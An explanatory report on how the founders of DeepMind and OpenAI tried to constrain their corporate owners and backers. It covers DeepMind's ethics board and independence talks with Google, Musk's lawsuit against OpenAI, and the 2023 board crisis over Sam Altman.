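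The three founders came to this goal with different concerns. Hassabis was mainly interested in science. Legg, a New Zealander Hassabis had met at University College London, already thought AGI could be dangerous, and in a 2011 interview he called it his number one risk for the century. Suleyman, a friend of Hassabis since their school days, wanted to apply the technology to social problems, especially health care.

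The founders started with £2 million, including £1.4 million from the investor Peter Thiel. By 2013 they had plenty of cash and a plan to fund the research by designing games, so they did not have to sell. But Hassabis spent much of that year negotiating with Google because it could offer far more money and computing power. Google paid $600 million, according to Hodson.

### Which conditions were in writing

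The evidence for the condition on military use comes mostly from the founders. Hassabis told the journalist Steven Levy in early 2015 that no technology from DeepMind would be used for military or intelligence purposes, and later press accounts repeat this without quoting a clause from the agreement.

The evidence for the second condition is somewhat better. Hodson reported that in the year before the sale, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement drafted by senior London barristers. It put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might be created, under the control of a panel called the Ethics Board, and was meant to stop Google from unilaterally taking over DeepMind's intellectual property. Hodson's account of the terms rests on one unnamed person familiar with the deal. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement and said only that ethics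 oversight had been a priority from its earliest days.

Hodson does not mention a military clause. The founders may have put one in the same agreement, in another document or in none.

Even if Hodson's source was right, the agreement had two weaknesses. The board's power began only with the creation of AGI, which has no agreed definition, so Google could argue indefinitely that AGI did not yet exist and meanwhile sell everything else the laboratory made. The agreement was also hard to enforce. Google and DeepMind had signed it as separate companies, but after the sale Google owned DeepMind. A parent company normally appoints its subsidiary's directors, so DeepMind could hardly have sued Google without Google's consent. The founders might have had a claim if they had signed personally, but nobody has reported that they did.

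### The ethics board

Hodson's sources said the Ethics Board had real power. One said it gave DeepMind "solid legal backing" to keep control of its most dangerous technology, and another said all three founders sat on it. DeepMind never published its members' names.

The *New York Times* reported in December 2023 that the board had met only once, in the summer of 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, with Musk attending. Musk helped found OpenAI in December 2015, partly out of fear of Google's lead in AI. The two accounts are compatible, since a board can keep its powers on paper without meeting, but the board provided no oversight in its first years.

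In October 2017 DeepMind announced an "ethics and society" unit to study the effects of new technologies, as IndustryWeek reported in *Alphabet's DeepMind Forms Ethics Unit for Artificial Intelligence* (2017). The unit did research and had no authority over what DeepMind or Google released.

### The talks about independence

By then the founders were trying to replace the conditions with something stronger, a legal structure that would give DeepMind some independence from its owner. They negotiated for years with Google and with Alphabet, the parent company Google created in 2015. The *Wall Street Journal* reporter Parmy Olson revealed the talks in May 2021, and *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarised the options that DeepMind's leaders had put forward.

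One was a partial spin-out, in which Alphabet would have kept only part of the company. DeepMind would then have had other owners to appeal to, but someone would still have had to cover its losses. It lost £282 million in 2017, Hodson reported, and the £54 million it billed that year was charged to other Alphabet companies. Alphabet would have had to find investors willing to share the losses, or keep covering them while giving up sole control.

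Another option was a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use, which in Britain is usually a company limited by guarantee, with members instead of shareholders. The founders argued that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021). This structure would have gone further than a spin-out, because Alphabet would have held no shares in a laboratory that it had bought and was still funding. Olson's *Supremacy* (2024) describes a related plan for a "global interest company", which would have served the public.

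Google ended the talks in late April 2021. Its reasons have to be inferred. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had called AI the key to the company's future, and Alphabet had spent billions of dollars on it. Giving up ownership would have made Google a customer of a laboratory it had controlled. Google also had no duty to agree, since the 2014 conditions, as Hodson describes them, did not promise DeepMind a change of legal form.

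The founders' bargaining power therefore came from the threat that they would leave. Hodson noted that many employees were more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, and that Google would rather have them in its own laboratory than at Facebook or Apple. The *New York Times* reported that when the founders tried to break away in 2017, Google raised the pay and stock awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed. One of Hodson's sources said that Alphabet had also delayed by two years the date when the founders could leave with their full proceeds from the sale.

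In 2014 DeepMind's founders wanted an ethics board to restrain Google. After later talks ended, an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives was to review DeepMind's work.

### Suleyman, Hassabis and the health business

Press accounts of the talks mostly treat DeepMind's leaders as a single party, and Hodson presents Hassabis as having protected its independence from the start. *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's book about Hassabis, gives Suleyman more of the credit. According to a LessWrong *Book review*, Suleyman was the leader keenest to press Google for an ethics and safety board. Both accounts could be right if Hassabis cared most about the laboratory's freedom to do its research and Suleyman cared most about outside control of the results.

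Suleyman's record on outside control was mixed. In 2016 he set up DeepMind Health, which built an app to warn hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse, and appointed an Independent Review Panel to scrutinise its work. One member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017. According to people familiar with the episode, Bracken thought the panel was largely window-dressing, and Suleyman scoffed when Bracken asked for the powers of a non-executive director. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. The panel's head, Julian Huppert, said its members could speak more freely than directors because they had no duty of confidentiality to the company.

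The panel could not stop Google from taking the business. In November 2018, five days after news of a new division, Google Health, DeepMind announced that its health team would join it. Partner hospitals had three days' notice. Suleyman had written in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services. DeepMind replied that no contract would move without the hospital's consent and that becoming a Google service did not make the data available to other Google products.

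Suleyman went on leave in 2019. Staff had complained that he bullied them, and DeepMind took away most of his management duties, as the *Wall Street Journal* later reported. He apologised for driving people too hard. That December he announced a move to a policy job at Google, and in 2024 he joined Microsoft to run its consumer AI business. His departure had little to do with DeepMind's mission, but it meant that the founder who had pushed hardest for the ethics board left while the talks were still going on.

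### The merger and the weapons pledge

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to avoid falling behind in the AI race (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*). OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November. About five months after consumers took it up, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime", and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn".

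The merger made the military condition almost impossible to apply, because DeepMind was no longer a separate laboratory with its own inventions. The merged unit, Google DeepMind, was building the Gemini models that Google sells to everyone, so a ban on military use of its work would have ended most of Google's military AI business.

Google made a separate pledge that covered the whole company. Thousands of its employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published a set of AI principles, which listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms. The principles were a public statement of policy that Google could change whenever it liked.

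On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. In a blog post announcing the new principles, Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google executive, argued that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together on aims that included national security. Someone who sincerely held this view might think the 2014 condition was out of date. But Hassabis was one of the three people who had asked for it, and if he no longer wanted Google to keep it, nobody else inside the company was in a strong position to object.

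### What the founders gained

The founders arguably did better by selling, and by staying, than they would have done alone. The £2 million they started with would have covered less than three days of DeepMind's 2017 loss. Google paid for the research behind AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and for which Hassabis shared a Nobel prize in 2024. An independent DeepMind would have had to compete with ChatGPT without Google's computers, or accept another rich company's terms to use theirs.

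Hassabis also had more influence after the merger than the independence talks could have given him, because he ran all of Google's main AI research. According to bdnews24 (2025), people who worked with him said that making money often came second to higher-minded aims. Three of them said he had made winning a Nobel Prize one of DeepMind's business objectives, and insiders said he had worked against some commercial efforts.

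This influence depended on his job, which he gave up in August 2026. He became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. He told staff in a memo that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture" (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). Two people familiar with his thinking said that nobody had pushed him out and that he had disliked being a technology executive (Albergotti, *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, 2026). Google did not appoint a new chief executive for the laboratory. Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, took over day-to-day operations from California and reports directly to Pichai, according to Fortune (2026). He told staff that the mission to build AI responsibly "does not change".

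On the same day, Google agreed to a looser arrangement with Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, who left with several colleagues to start a public benefit corporation called Discovery Loop. Google will invest in the company and provide its cloud services. Dean said the company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. The arrangement is close to the partial spin-out that Google had refused DeepMind, though it involves a few researchers rather than a whole laboratory.

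### The staff take up the conditions

Employees have since made demands much like the founders'. In May 2024 nearly 200 of them, about 5 percent of the laboratory's staff, signed a letter asking it to end its contracts with military organisations, as *Time* reported that August. In April 2026 Google announced a classified AI contract with the Pentagon. It lets the military use Google's models for "any lawful purpose", according to Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Workers in UK Launch Union Bid Over Military AI Deals*.

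On 5 May staff in London asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. They wanted Google to restore its ban on AI for weapons and mass surveillance, set up independent ethics oversight and let employees refuse projects on moral grounds, according to Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Staff in London Launch Union Drive Over Military AI Deals*. Organisers cited a 98 percent vote in favour among the laboratory's CWU members, but Fortune noted that the wider staff had not voted.

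Google rejected the DeepMind UK staff's move to unionise on 20 May and offered talks through a public mediation body (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). The unions thought the talks went badly, and on 12 November they applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that settles such disputes, to trigger a ballot. Google DeepMind said it had "acted in good faith from the outset" (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026).

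Other employees have left, including Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined in 2023 to work on electricity grids. She resigned in October over the Pentagon contract and Google's work for Israel, writing to colleagues that she no longer believed the technology would have "a net positive impact on society" (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). London staff have also complained that legally binding terms restrict what they can say in public (Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*).

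According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), a ballot of about 1,200 London employees was approaching by 1 December, and a simple majority of those voting would win union recognition. But recognition through the committee obliges an employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holiday. Employees could negotiate over ethics oversight or a right to refuse projects only if Google agreed. The organisers have said they may also turn to protests and research strikes.

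## OpenAI: the founders' break with Elon Musk and his lawsuit

Elon Musk founded OpenAI with Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator; Greg Brockman, a software engineer; and Ilya Sutskever, a leading AI researcher. They thought that "someone other than Google" should develop artificial general intelligence. In 2017 Musk fell out with the other three over a planned for-profit arm and who would control it, and he left in February 2018. He sued OpenAI in 2024, and in May 2026 he lost the main part of his case because he had waited too long to sue.

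### What the founders wrote down in 2015

The lawsuit made many of the founders' private emails and notes public. In a January 2026 ruling, the trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, set out the facts that neither side disputed (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

The certificate of incorporation that the founders filed in Delaware had the clearest legal force of the 2015 documents. In it they stated that OpenAI's purpose was to fund "research, development and distribution" of AI technology, that the technology would benefit the public, that OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", and that it would not exist for anyone's private gain.

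The founders agreed in emails that safety should be "a first-class requirement" and that the foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". When they announced OpenAI, they named Musk and Altman as co-chairs and said that donors had committed $1 billion. By August 2016, Microsoft was selling OpenAI computing power at a discount, and it described OpenAI's goal in a presentation as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

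Early on, when Altman texted Musk to ask for $30 million over five years, Musk replied that governance was critical because he did not want to fund something that went "in what turns out to be the wrong direction", according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). Weeks later Altman wrote that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit with a "crystal clear focus" on developing AI safely and distributing it widely.

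The founders wanted an open, nonprofit laboratory, but the wording of the certificate did not guarantee one. The words "seek to" and "when applicable" let the directors decide when to publish, and the passages that Gonzalez Rogers quoted do not forbid OpenAI from owning a company that pays investors, which American law allows charities to do. Musk assumed that OpenAI would never become mainly a business, and the emails gave him good reason to. But as far as the court record shows, nobody made this a written condition of his gifts or gave him a veto. He could hold the others to his view only through his board seat and the money he had not yet given.

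### How much Musk gave

Gonzalez Rogers put Musk's donations at about $38 million. Musk gave $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and paid $12.7 million towards office space between September 2016 and September 2020. Press reports, including Fortune (2025), had long used $44 million or $45 million. Law360's running list of its coverage, *Musk v. Altman et al*, gives $45 million on 7 January 2026 and $38 million on 16 January, the day after her ruling. The lower figure is more reliable because it comes from evidence neither side disputed.

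OpenAI never received most of the promised $1 billion. OpenAI (2025) told the court that its tax filings show about $133 million in donations from all donors between 2016 and 2020, so Musk gave more than a quarter of the total.

Musk donated to OpenAI indirectly, first through YC.org, a charity that collected donations for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption, and then through donor-advised funds at the investment firms Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund takes the tax deduction at once but gives up ownership of the money, and can then only advise the fund on where to send it. OpenAI later based one of its main defences on this arrangement.

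### The quarrel over control in 2017

By 2017 the founders thought that building AGI would take far more money than donors would give. They spent six weeks in August and September arguing about OpenAI's future structure, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. Much of the argument was about a for-profit company that would raise money for the nonprofit, and about who would run it.

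OpenAI said in a 2024 statement that Musk had wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. Musk told the jury that the others would not give him a fair share of the equity, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Altman, who also wanted to be chief executive, testified that the co-founders had asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died. He recalled Musk answering "maybe it should pass to my children", according to the entertainment site Attack of the Fanboy.

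In an email that OpenAI later published, Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on 20 September on behalf of himself and Brockman. He objected that the proposed terms gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control" over AGI, when OpenAI was meant to stop anyone from having that power. He also asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to Altman. Musk replied the same day that he had "had enough". He said the others could leave and start something of their own or carry on with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and he would give no more money until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool "providing free funding for you to create a startup".

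Altman answered the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman sent a similar assurance through Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk. These are the clearest promises in the record, but by then Musk had already made most of his donations to OpenAI. He stopped his quarterly donations that year and gave just under $10 million after he left the board, all of it for rent.

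Brockman's private notes cast doubt on the assurances. In September he called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. In November he concluded that he and Sutskever really wanted a "b-corp", probably meaning a public benefit corporation. He did not want to tell Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He also thought it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him".

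Musk's lawyers treated Brockman's notes as close to a confession. The notes can also be read as the thoughts of someone trying not to lie, and OpenAI announced its for-profit arm 16 months later, not three. But after writing that he wanted something else, Brockman kept telling Musk until January 2018 that OpenAI would do its best to remain a nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers ruled that the notes could be read as showing an intent to deceive.

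In February 2018 Musk proposed that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", which would pay for its research. The plan would have tied OpenAI to a listed company that he ran, which fits badly with his later case against a commercial OpenAI, though he had insisted throughout the talks that it remain philanthropic. The others did not accept the plan. He resigned from the board on 20 February and agreed to keep donating and advising. Altman testified that he "felt like he had abandoned us", according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

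Both sides had considered making OpenAI at least partly commercial. Gonzalez Rogers noted in March 2025 that some evidence suggested Musk had considered this himself, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. The two sides disagreed most sharply about who would be in charge afterwards.

### The capped-profit company of 2019

Within weeks of Musk's departure, Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He could not imagine that they had funded an open project to gather talent so that OpenAI could build a "closed, for profit thing on its back".

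On 11 March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a for-profit partnership controlled by its nonprofit. Investors and employees could receive profits up to a limit, and the nonprofit would share in whatever was left. OpenAI said the partnership put its mission ahead of investors' returns.

The limit on investors' profits was very high. An OpenAI witness put it "north of $250 billion", and investors had to reach it before the nonprofit received any of the remaining profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 and could receive up to $20 billion. It added $2 billion in 2021 with a limit of $12 billion, and agreed in 2023 to invest another $10 billion with a limit of $60 billion. That last limit did little to restrain Microsoft, because it was to grow by 20 percent a year from January 2025 and would have passed $120 billion in January 2028.

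The nonprofit also moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the for-profit business. It still controlled the business but had no researchers of its own left, unlike Craig Venter's institute after it split from Human Genome Sciences.

Under the new arrangements, Microsoft had the exclusive right to commercialise one of OpenAI's models for one year, during which OpenAI could not open source it. In April 2020 OpenAI rewrote its certificate of incorporation to say that its purpose was to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" and that, instead of seeking to open source its technology, it would "seek to distribute it for the public benefit when applicable". The amendment removed the certificate's only explicit commitment to open source, though that commitment had been weak from the start. Musk had left the board two years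 earlier and had no vote on the change.

Musk had some warning of the new structure. Altman sent him draft terms for the partnership in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, but Musk answered neither. On the day of the announcement, he asked Altman to make clear that he had "no financial interest in the for-profit arm". But Altman had told him that investors "should never expect a profit", and Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told him the size of the cap or that the nonprofit had moved nearly all its assets. In September 2020, after reports that Microsoft had exclusively licensed the language model GPT-3, Musk said publicly that this seemed "the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. He made his last payment the same month.

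### From a founding agreement to a charitable trust

Musk sued on 29 February 2024 in a California state court, alleging that Altman and Brockman had broken a "founding agreement" to keep OpenAI open and nonprofit. He withdrew the case in June, the day before a hearing on whether the court should dismiss it. On 5 August he sued again in federal court. He and his own AI company, xAI, eventually brought 26 claims, about half of which the court dismissed at an early stage. The table shows the outcomes of the main ones.

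| Claim | Musk's argument | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of an express contract | The founders had made a binding agreement about what OpenAI would be | The judge dismissed it before the two sides exchanged evidence |
| Breach of an implied contract | The founders' words and conduct amounted to an agreement | Musk dropped it in October 2025, when the judge made him choose between this and unjust enrichment |
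| Breach of charitable trust | He gave money for a particular charitable purpose, which OpenAI abandoned | The court dismissed it in May 2026 as too late |
| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI and its leaders kept gains that they owed to his gifts | The court dismissed it in May 2026 as too late |
| Fraud and constructive fraud | Altman and Brockman gave him assurances that they did not mean | The judge refused to dismiss them in January 2026, but they did not go to the jury |
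| Aiding a breach of duty (against Microsoft) | Microsoft invested knowing that OpenAI was betraying its donors | It failed along with the charitable trust claim |
| Antitrust and unfair competition | The alliance between OpenAI and Microsoft harms competition | The judge left them for a second phase of the case |

By the time of the trial, Musk was no longer arguing that the founders had a contract. The charitable trust claim suited his evidence better because it depends on what the donor intended. A plaintiff must show that the donor meant to create a trust, that the trust had property, and that its purpose was charitable. Musk still needed standing, which courts have usually refused to donors.

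OpenAI argued that the California Supreme Court had settled the matter in 1964, when it allowed people with a special interest in a charitable trust to sue alongside the attorney general. OpenAI read the decision to mean that a donor had such an interest only if the property might one day return to them. Gonzalez Rogers relied instead on the Restatement of Trusts, a summary of American trust law that judges often follow. The 1959 edition expressly barred the person who created a charitable trust from enforcing it, but the 2012 edition expressly allows it. OpenAI objected that no California court had adopted this change. Gonzalez Rogers answered that the state's courts routinely consult the newer edition. She added that in 2005 one of them had let a donor sue the University of California, Los Angeles, over a surgery professorship it had not properly filled. That donor had attached detailed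 conditions to the gift, so the case helps Musk only if he did something similar.

OpenAI also argued that Musk had lost any interest in the money when he gave it to the donor-advised funds. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed because Musk had kept the right to advise the funds, they had followed his advice, and a contrary rule would leave many charitable trusts without anyone to enforce them.

OpenAI's remaining argument was that a gift for a charity's general purposes creates no trust, and that its tax filings reported no restricted gifts. Musk testified that he had given on the conditions that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers thought that conditions this broad could be enough to create a trust, since a gift to a hospital for medical research creates one even though research is part of what the hospital does. She left it to the trial to determine whether Musk had attached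 the conditions. In March 2025, when she refused to block OpenAI's restructuring, she had called the existence of a trust a "toss-up".

Her view of standing would help donors in many other disputes. But it does not bind other courts, and a higher court may never review it because the case was decided on a different issue.

### The evidence at the trial

The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026, and more than 20 witnesses testified over 11 days. Musk sought remedies that a judge grants rather than a jury, such as the return of gains and the removal of OpenAI's leaders. The nine jurors therefore only advised Gonzalez Rogers on liability, and she reserved the question of remedies for herself, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*.

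Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI's for-profit arm to a gift shop that takes over its museum and sells the Picassos. He relied on the texts of 2015, Brockman's notes and the transfer of staff and technology out of the nonprofit. He also pointed to what the defendants had gained. Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, and Altman held stakes worth more than $1.65 billion in companies including Helion Energy and Cerebras, which had signed multibillion-dollar deals with OpenAI. Molo questioned Altman's honesty, citing the board's brief dismissal of him in 2023.

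The defendants replied that Musk had stopped paying because he could not have control, and had sued only after starting xAI as a competitor in 2023. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), their lawyer Sarah Eddy argued that his money had come without conditions. They also noted that the nonprofit's stake in the business was worth about $200 billion, making it one of the richest charities in the world. The stake's value is a defence against the charge that they had emptied the charity, but not against the charge that they had changed its purpose.

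Eddy told the jurors that no document and no other witness supported Musk, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). Brockman's notes are an obvious exception, at least on whether the others were frank with Musk in 2017. The defence had a stronger argument when it attacked his motives, because in 2025 he had led a group of investors who offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI, and he was developing AGI in his own for-profit company.

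The jurors heard little about the danger from AI that had brought the founders together. Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from arguing about AI safety, because the case concerned an alleged breach of trust. She also refused to let Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, tell the jury that AGI might cause human extinction.

### The dates that decided the case

The jury reached a verdict on 18 May after deliberating for less than two hours. The jurors found that Musk had brought both claims too late, so they skipped the questions about fault, as the verdict form instructed, according to Exlitem, a legal news site.

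According to FindLaw, Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. He sued on 5 August 2024, so the first claim was timely only if he had not discovered the alleged wrongs, and had no good reason to discover them, before August 2021. For the second claim, the cutoff was August 2022.

Musk said he discovered the breach in late 2022, when he learned of Microsoft's $10 billion investment. He argued that OpenAI had changed gradually, that its announcements had hidden the extent of the change, and that the breach was not complete until the Microsoft deal removed the profit caps. (The deal did set a cap, but a rising one.) OpenAI relied on earlier events, including the end of his quarterly donations in 2017 and the creation of the for-profit company in 2019. Musk's own statements also hurt his case. In pretrial testimony, he had said that he began to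 suspect in 2017 that he was "being swindled", and he had complained publicly about Microsoft's influence almost a year before the earlier cut-off.

The time limit for suing made Musk's case harder to argue. The more clearly the 2019 company broke the founders' promise, the sooner he should have noticed. If he argued that Altman and Brockman had hidden their plans well, OpenAI could produce the draft terms that Altman had sent him.

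Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims from the bench, saying she would issue a short written ruling. She thought there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding and had been prepared to dismiss the claims "on the spot".

Neither she nor the jury decided the merits, including whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman breached it, or whether anyone gained unjustly. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality". William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence, called it a substantive decision and said the jury had found that Musk's stories were "not facts". The jurors had rejected Musk's account of when he learned of the changes, but they made no finding about the rest of his story.

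### The damages and the appeal

Reports of what Musk sought range from $134 billion to $180 billion. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) uses a figure in between, and SiliconANGLE (2026) cites a CNBC report of up to $180 billion. The lowest figure has the best support because it comes from the testimony of Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan. He traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, about 3,500 times the amount donated. Wazzan had been testifying for an hour when the verdict came in, so the judge never ruled on his method. Musk wanted the money to go to OpenAI's nonprofit, not to himself. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the for-profit structure.

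Musk said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. Molo planned to ask permission to appeal before the court dealt with the remaining claims. The appeal will be hard to win because Musk lost on a question of fact, and appeal courts seldom overturn findings of fact. His lawyers were still preparing it in late May, according to *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026). By early December, no ruling had been publicly reported, and it was unclear whether he had formally filed the appeal.

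The rest of the lawsuit continues. In July Gonzalez Rogers issued an order that could let the antitrust claims go forward, although she has been sceptical of them (Swift and Wilts, 2026, *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*). OpenAI has counterclaims against Musk for unfair competition and interfering with its business.

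## OpenAI: the 2023 board, the staff and the attorneys general

Elon Musk lost the main part of his suit against OpenAI because he filed it too late. The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit and the attorneys general of California and Delaware were in a stronger legal position. The directors could dismiss the chief executive, and they did so in November 2023 but reinstated him within five days. The attorneys general could challenge a change in the charity's structure, and in 2025 they used that power to obtain terms that still bind the company.

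### The powers of the 2023 board

By 2023 Microsoft had agreed to invest $13 billion in OpenAI, but no investor had a seat on the board. The nonprofit controlled the for-profit business, including its management, according to *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics. The nonprofit had also reserved the right to govern AGI, which Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology did not cover. The board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI.

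The board chose its own members but had not replaced three directors who left earlier in 2023. That left six, so four votes were enough to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. The other directors were Greg Brockman, the president, who chaired the board; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

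### The five days

Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). At the directors' request, he wrote a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent the 52-page memo only to the independent directors, as he confirmed in the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*.

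On Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

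Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. Meanwhile the remaining directors met Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI employees, to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever later testified that he was "not excited" about the idea. On Sunday night the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

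On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley still had three of the four remaining votes, so they could lawfully have held out. Late on Tuesday they agreed to take Altman back. D'Angelo kept his seat and the other three directors left. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board. Altman returned without a board seat and agreed to an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his dismissal.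 He then rejoined the board.

### The reasons that came out later

The directors explained more fully why they had removed Altman at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in 2026. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause". The directors had seen a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and "his resistance of board oversight", according to Click2Houston (2026). McCauley described a culture of lying that had spread to other leaders.

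Murati gave the most specific example. Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that when she was asked under oath whether he was telling the truth, she said no.

WilmerHale found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. That is consistent with the testimony, in which the directors mainly complained that they could not supervise Altman. Part-time directors depend on the chief executive for most of what they know. If they cannot trust what they hear, their right to stop a dangerous project is of little use, since they may not learn about it in time.

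The witnesses had interests of their own. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats, and Murati and Sutskever had since founded AI companies that compete with OpenAI. When Musk's lawyer told Altman that business associates had called him a liar, Altman answered, "I have heard people say that", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

### Why legal control was not enough

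The directors controlled a company whose value lay mostly in its staff, who were free to leave. California does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, and Microsoft offered all OpenAI employees jobs at matching pay. Microsoft also had the computers and a licence to the existing models, so the staff could have continued much of the same work a week later. Their threat to leave was therefore close to a fork, in which developers copy a project and continue it separately, and they stood to lose far less than in an ordinary walkout.

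The employees also had money at stake. They held units that entitled them to a share of the business's profits, and OpenAI was preparing to let them sell some at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times the figure from earlier that year. The units would have been worth little if the company had collapsed, so even employees with no opinion about Altman's honesty had a strong reason to want him back before the sale fell through.

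Nobody can say how many employees signed the letter for financial reasons. Some feared that OpenAI would fall apart. Rosie Campbell, a former safety researcher there, testified that she had understood Altman's return to be the best way to prevent that. The signatories also complained that the directors had produced no written evidence for their allegations. Money does not explain Sutskever's conduct well either. He had turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), and he risked a stake now worth about $7 billion when he voted to dismiss Altman.

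Votes mattered less than the founders might have expected. Although the units carried none, they gave nearly all the staff the same reason to resist the board, and Microsoft's offer gave them a way to do it.

### Whether the board should have acted

On one view, the directors had a proper reason to dismiss Altman but went about it badly. The law professor David Schizer, an expert witness for Musk, testified that a nonprofit's board may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission, according to Piedmont Exedra. He also said that a board cannot accept the release of a model without a required safety review, though he was assuming that Musk's lawyers would prove their version of the facts. The directors had not prepared the investors or the staff, and had no lasting successor ready. Sutskever said in his deposition that they had rushed the process because they lacked experience.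 Much of his evidence against Altman came from Murati, who signed the letter against the board three days after the dismissal.

Others think the directors should not have acted at all. The directors had not identified a product that was about to cause harm, and they could have responded to Altman's evasiveness by expanding the board or demanding written reports. Instead they risked destroying the organisation. According to the employees' letter, the board had told OpenAI's executives that allowing the organisation to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Some critics go further and argue that people appointed to guard a mission can hold too much power over a company.

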